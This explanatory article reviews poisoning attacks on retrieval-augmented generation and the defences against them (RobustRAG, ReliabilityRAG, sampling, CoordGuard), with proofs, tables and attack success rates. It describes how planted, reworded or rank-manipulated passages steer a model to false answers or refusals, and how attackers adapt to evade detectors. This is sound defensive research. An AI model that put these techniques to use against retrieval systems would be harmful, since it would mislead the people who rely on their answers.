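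Each planted text had to resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to select it, and had to lead the model to the false answer when it was the only text the model read. The size of the database gave little protection, because a planted text competes only with the few texts that address the same question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later showed that a single planted text can be enough, and found that most of 50 sampled questions had fewer than three relevant texts among the top five retrieved.

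### A separate answer from each document

Ordinary RAG puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so one planted passage can change how the model treats the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called RobustRAG. It has the model answer from each passage separately, so that a planted passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it, and then combines the answers.

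For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. Suppose it retrieves ten passages and an attacker plants one, which pushes the lowest-ranked honest passage off the list. If six of the remaining nine answers are B and three are C, the planted passage can at most narrow the vote to six against four, and B still wins. In general, the winner stays the same if its lead among the remaining honest answers is larger than the number of planted passages. This holds whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

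Votes on free text are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG counts keywords. Each answer can add at most one to a keyword's count, and the model writes the final answer using only the frequent keywords. Another version runs the model on each passage separately and adds up the probabilities it gives to each possible next word.

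When one of ten passages was planted, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions. Actual attacks did less damage than the guarantee allows, producing the attacker's answer in at most 15% of cases, compared with up to 97% for an undefended system on the same short-answer questions.

To calculate these percentages on a test set, the researchers needed the passages as they were before the attack and the correct answer to each question. A live system has neither, so it can't show users whether the guarantee covers a particular answer.

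The guarantee no longer holds when five of the ten passages are planted. It can fail with far fewer, because a genuine passage that doesn't address the question adds no useful vote. If only three genuine passages contain the answer, three planted ones can match them, and in a data void one may be enough.

### The largest set without contradictions

In September 2025, a team that included three of RobustRAG's developers released a different system. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, object that reducing answers to keywords loses information, and that RobustRAG makes no use of the search engine's ranking. Their system first selects documents that agree, then lets the model answer from the full text of those documents:

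1. The model answers the question from each document separately. The system drops documents that don't contain an answer.
2. A smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The system finds the largest set of documents in which no two answers contradict each other.
4. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.

Step 3 searches for what is known in graph theory as a maximum independent set. Each document is a point, a line joins any two documents that contradict each other, and the system looks for the largest group of points with no lines between them.

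Shen and colleagues illustrate this with five documents, two of them planted. The table adds an invented question, "Which car sells best?", to their example.

| Document, by rank | Answer | Contradictions found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Aster | with 4 |
| 2 | The Aster | with 4 |
| 3 | The Aster, in every month | with 4 and 5 |
| 4 (planted) | The Borel | with 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 (planted) | The Borel, in most months | with 3 |

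Document 5 should also contradict documents 1 and 2, but the checker missed this, so it found two sets of three documents without contradictions: 1, 2 and 3, and 1, 2 and 5. The planted pair, 4 and 5, is smaller, so the system compares only the two larger sets. It goes from the top rank down and keeps 1, 2 and 3, because the sets first differ at documents 3 and 5, and 3 ranks higher. If the planted document had ranked third and the honest one fifth, the same rule would have kept the planted one. The model might still have answered correctly, since two of its three documents would have been honest.

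### Sampling from longer lists

The system finds the largest set by checking every subset of the documents. Ten documents have 1,024 subsets and twenty have about a million, which a computer can check in milliseconds. Fifty documents have more than 10¹⁵, so the system samples from longer lists instead. It draws twenty pairs of documents, and the model answers from each pair. The system then looks for the largest set of pairs whose answers don't contradict each other.

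Higher-ranked documents are more likely to enter a sample. In the experiments, each document had 90% of the weight of the one above it, a fixed rule that doesn't require learning reliability weights. If the planted documents together hold 10% of the total weight, a sample of two contains none of them with probability 0.9², or 0.81, so about 16 of the 20 samples should be clean. Shen and colleagues calculate that at least half will be clean with a probability of at least 97.86%.

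### What the proofs assume

The proof for the short list is simple if the contradiction checker never makes a mistake. Honest documents agree with each other, so they form a set without contradictions. A planted document contradicts every honest one, so any set without contradictions that includes a planted document can contain only planted documents. As long as fewer than half of the documents are planted, the honest ones are the largest set without contradictions, and the system selects exactly those.

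Honest documents can disagree, so on a contested question the system may keep one legitimate view and discard another. Planted documents also don't always contradict honest ones. Shen and colleagues argue that an attacker who promotes a product must produce an answer that differs from the honest ones, which the checker can then detect. That is reasonable when the question is which car sells best, but two pages that recommend different restaurants in Austin don't contradict each other, even if one of the restaurants is made up.

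A second theorem covers a checker that makes mistakes. It assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are planted, that mistakes are rare, and that a mistake on one pair doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. The probability of selecting any planted document then shrinks exponentially as the list grows.

The requirement that the checker's errors be rare is demanding. For twenty documents with four planted, one choice of constants that the proof allows requires the checker to find false contradictions in fewer than 1.6% of honest pairs and to miss no more than about a quarter of real contradictions. The checker used in the experiments was wrong on about 9% of pairs in a standard test and 30% in a deliberately difficult one. Those tests don't measure quite the same errors as the proof limits, but their results give little reason to think the condition holds.

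The method may work well beyond what the theorem covers. In simulations with 5% false contradictions and 20–40% missed ones, it almost never selected a planted document until about three of ten, or seven of twenty, were planted. But the simulations also treated the checker's mistakes as independent. If the checker misses the contradiction between a planted answer and an honest one, it will probably miss it again when comparing the planted answer with another honest answer that says the same thing.

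The 97.86% also assumes a perfect checker. It is the probability that at least half of the samples are clean. The theorem for imperfect checkers requires at least four-fifths to be clean, or 16 of 20, and with the same weights the probability of that is about 67%.

### Results with and without an attack

Shen and colleagues tested the systems on answering questions about the news and writing short biographies. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents. In the attacks, the researchers replaced one of the ten with a false document. The news columns give the percentage of correct answers, and the biography columns give an AI judge's score out of 100.

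| System | News, no attack | News, false document first | News, false document last | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, false document first | Biographies, false document last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77 | 45 | 55 | 81 | 75 | 73 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 67 | 68 | 61 | 61 | 65 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80 | 79 | 80 |

With only 100 news questions, differences of a few points may be due to chance. ReliabilityRAG's advantage over RobustRAG is clearest on the biographies, where RobustRAG's keywords leave out much of what a biography needs. ReliabilityRAG loses almost no performance when there is no attack, which matters because most searches probably return no planted pages.

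The researchers also planted several documents at the bottom of the list, this time containing instructions to the model. When four of the ten documents were planted, Mistral 7B answered about 52% of the news questions correctly with ReliabilityRAG and 26% with RobustRAG. For this test, they replaced every document that lacked the right answer with a rewording of one that contained it. Only 19–31% of the original search results contained the answer, so the honest majority in the test included copies. The system counts reworded copies as separate documents, and it would count a manipulator's copies the same way.

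### If the ranking is manipulated

ReliabilityRAG relies on the search ranking because search companies have fought spam for over two decades, which makes a top position hard to reach. Xiang and colleagues do not rely on it because attackers can manipulate rankings. The better assumption depends on the question. Attackers will struggle to get a false page to the top for "best-selling car", but they can easily do so in a data void.

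For a short list, much of the guarantee holds even if someone manipulates the ranking. The proofs depend on how many documents are planted, and their positions matter only in a tie. A false article at the top, as in the *Synthetic Web* experiment, counts as one document. But the ranking also determines which documents make the list, and someone who can push one page into the top ten may be able to push in five.

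Sampling is much more sensitive to position. With the weights used for fifty documents, the top document has about 10% of the total weight and the last twenty together have less than 4%, so a manipulator who controls those twenty has little influence. The table shows what happens if the planted pages are at the top instead.

| Planted pages at the top of fifty | Share of the total weight | Chance that a sample of two is clean |
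|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 81% |
| 2 | 19% | 65% |
| 3 | 27% | 53% |
| 4 | 35% | 43% |

When four of the 50 documents are planted pages, most samples contain at least one of them, so the guarantee no longer applies.

In the experiments, Mistral 7B with sampling gave the attacker's answer to about 22% of the news questions when a single planted page came first, compared with 1% when it came last. Part of the reason is that the system drops documents without an answer, which gives the top page an even larger share of the weight. RobustRAG did better when the planted page came first.

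Shen and colleagues also tested an attack meant to get past the contradiction checker, using an answer that mentions both the true and the false option. When the planted page came first, the system selected it for 72% of questions instead of 61%. Accuracy did not fall, because the model then usually chose the option that the other documents supported. They tested only this one attack and recommend testing others.

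More recent defences have similar limits. *PRA-RAG* (2026) calculates an upper bound on how far planted passages can shift the meaning of the combined evidence. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes passages that stand out from the rest, but its guarantee also assumes an honest majority. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) filters documents during retrieval, but its developers acknowledge that this may fail if the planted document matches the question well.

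### Six passages that look unlike each other

Rewording each copy can also help a manipulator outnumber the honest pages. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) tests this with 2,982 questions. For each question, a small language model wrote six passages that supported the same false answer in different words. Two passages for the same question shared 32% of their combined vocabulary on average, and no pair shared more than 60%.

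They compared these passages with six near-identical copies on 500 sampled questions. One filter measured shared words, and the other measured embedding similarity.

| Filter and threshold | Groups of near-identical copies caught | Groups of varied passages caught | Honest pairs on the same topic wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words, 0.60 | 100% | 0% | not reported |
| Embeddings, 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
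| Embeddings, 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embeddings, 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The word filter fails completely, but the embedding filter works better than Lee and Kim suggest. At a threshold of 0.95, it catches most of the groups. They stress that it flags nine times as many honest pairs as at 0.99, but that is still only 1.8% of honest pairs. However, ten search results make 45 pairs, so if false alarms were unrelated, ten honest passages on one topic would trigger a false alarm more than half the time.

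The researchers chose six passages so that the passages could fill most of the top ten results. When the passages had to compete for places, about four got in on average, and at least one got in for 92% to 100% of questions. In a separate test called Forced Exposure, the researchers always gave the model six planted passages, plus two passages that supported the correct answer and two others.

Varied wording made the false claim more convincing as well as harder to filter. With six planted passages in the prompt, Qwen2.5 72B gave the false answer to 22.8% of questions when the passages varied and 4.0% when they were near-identical. Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern in the earlier test on planted products. The near-identical passages were still harmful, as Qwen answered 16.4% of questions correctly with them, compared with 19.2% with varied passages, because it more often refused to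 answer or gave some other wrong answer.

Most studies of these attacks count only how often the model gives the attacker's answer. In this benchmark, refusals and other wrong answers made up 47–66% of all answers when the passages competed for places, but they made up 52–71% even without an attack, partly because the scoring was strict. The effect of the planted passages is clearer on questions that a model had answered correctly before the attack. The table shows what happened to those answers under Forced Exposure.

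| Model | Still correct | Planted answer | Refusal | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 26% | 31% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23% | 21% | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29% | 27% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 27% | 39% | 11% |

For every model, more than 60% of the lost answers became refusals or other errors, so a test that counts only planted answers would miss most of the damage. (Some of GPT-OSS's other errors were answers that ran past its length limit.) A refusal is usually better for the reader than a false answer, but it may be all a manipulator wants. For example, a company trying to hide a product recall benefits if the system doesn't answer whether there was one.

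### Detecting groups by their embeddings

Voting rules treat agreement as a sign of truth, but unusually close agreement among passages may also be a sign of coordination. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2027), released in October 2026 ahead of a conference, describes CoordGuard, a detector that looks for groups of passages that agree this closely.

The researchers first measured how often three planted passages reached the top five. At least one did for 94.1% of the test questions, and all three did for 52.9%, giving them a majority of the five. These rates are high partly because the researchers added the passages directly to a list of 50 candidates. When the passages also had to get through the first stage of the search, the rates fell to 76.6% and 19.9%.

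Li and colleagues then tested simplified versions of RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG that gave short answers. The two versions always produced the same result. The attack succeeded 23% of the time with one planted passage in the top five, 52% with two, and 59% with three. Two planted passages could succeed without being a majority because the three honest passages often disagreed or didn't contain the answer. These results don't contradict the proofs, because the proofs' conditions weren't met.

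CoordGuard compares the embeddings of the retrieved passages. For each pair, it multiplies the similarity between the two passages by the lower of their similarities to the question. If two passages have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and 0.8 and 0.6 to the question, the result is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The detector links pairs whose result is well above the median for that question. It then scores each group of linked passages by how similar they are to each other, how relevant they are to the question and how many there are.

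The detector can remove the highest-scoring group every time, or only when that group's score is unusually high compared with honest search results. The table shows both versions on Natural Questions with Qwen2.5 7B. Attack success is the share of questions that received the planted answer, counting only questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top five.

| Defence | Correct answers without an attack | Attack success |
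|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Simplified voting | 21.6% | 51.2% |
| CoordGuard, removes a group whenever it finds one | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| CoordGuard, removes only unusually high-scoring groups | 31.5% | 33.1% |

The stricter version removes a group of passages for about 90% of honest questions, because good passages about the same fact also resemble each other. Performance dropped most when the evidence for an answer came from a single source, and by only 1.6 percentage points on HotpotQA. *GuardRAG* (2026) also removes suspicious groups, so it too risks discarding passages that genuinely agree.

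Removing the planted passages often does not restore the right answer. On questions where the undefended model had given the planted answer, the stricter version led to a correct answer 21% of the time and a different wrong answer 61% of the time. Replacing the removed passages with relevant ones from further down the list raised the share of correct answers to 40%, but in that test the lower ranks contained no planted passages.

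### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about the detector can choose passages that get a lower score. Against the stricter version, this raised attack success only from 18% to 22%, compared with 59% without a defence. Passages that supported the false answer with different arguments did not get past this version more often, probably because they still had to match the question. A set of less closely coordinated passages succeeded 29% of the time.

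The version that removes only high-scoring groups is easier to evade when its threshold is higher. With the threshold at the top 5% of scores for honest results, the adapted passages triggered a removal in 13% of cases instead of 33%, and the attack succeeded about half the time. With the threshold at the top 20%, adapting did not help the attacker. Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises passages against the complete system, so these results may be too favourable to the detector.

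A manipulator can also adapt by publishing less. When the researchers varied only the number of planted passages in the top five, attack success against the stricter version was 21% with one passage, 7% with two and 8% with three. A lone passage has no other planted passage to form a group with. Voting is weaker against larger numbers of planted passages, so using both methods might work better than either alone, provided enough honest pages address the question.
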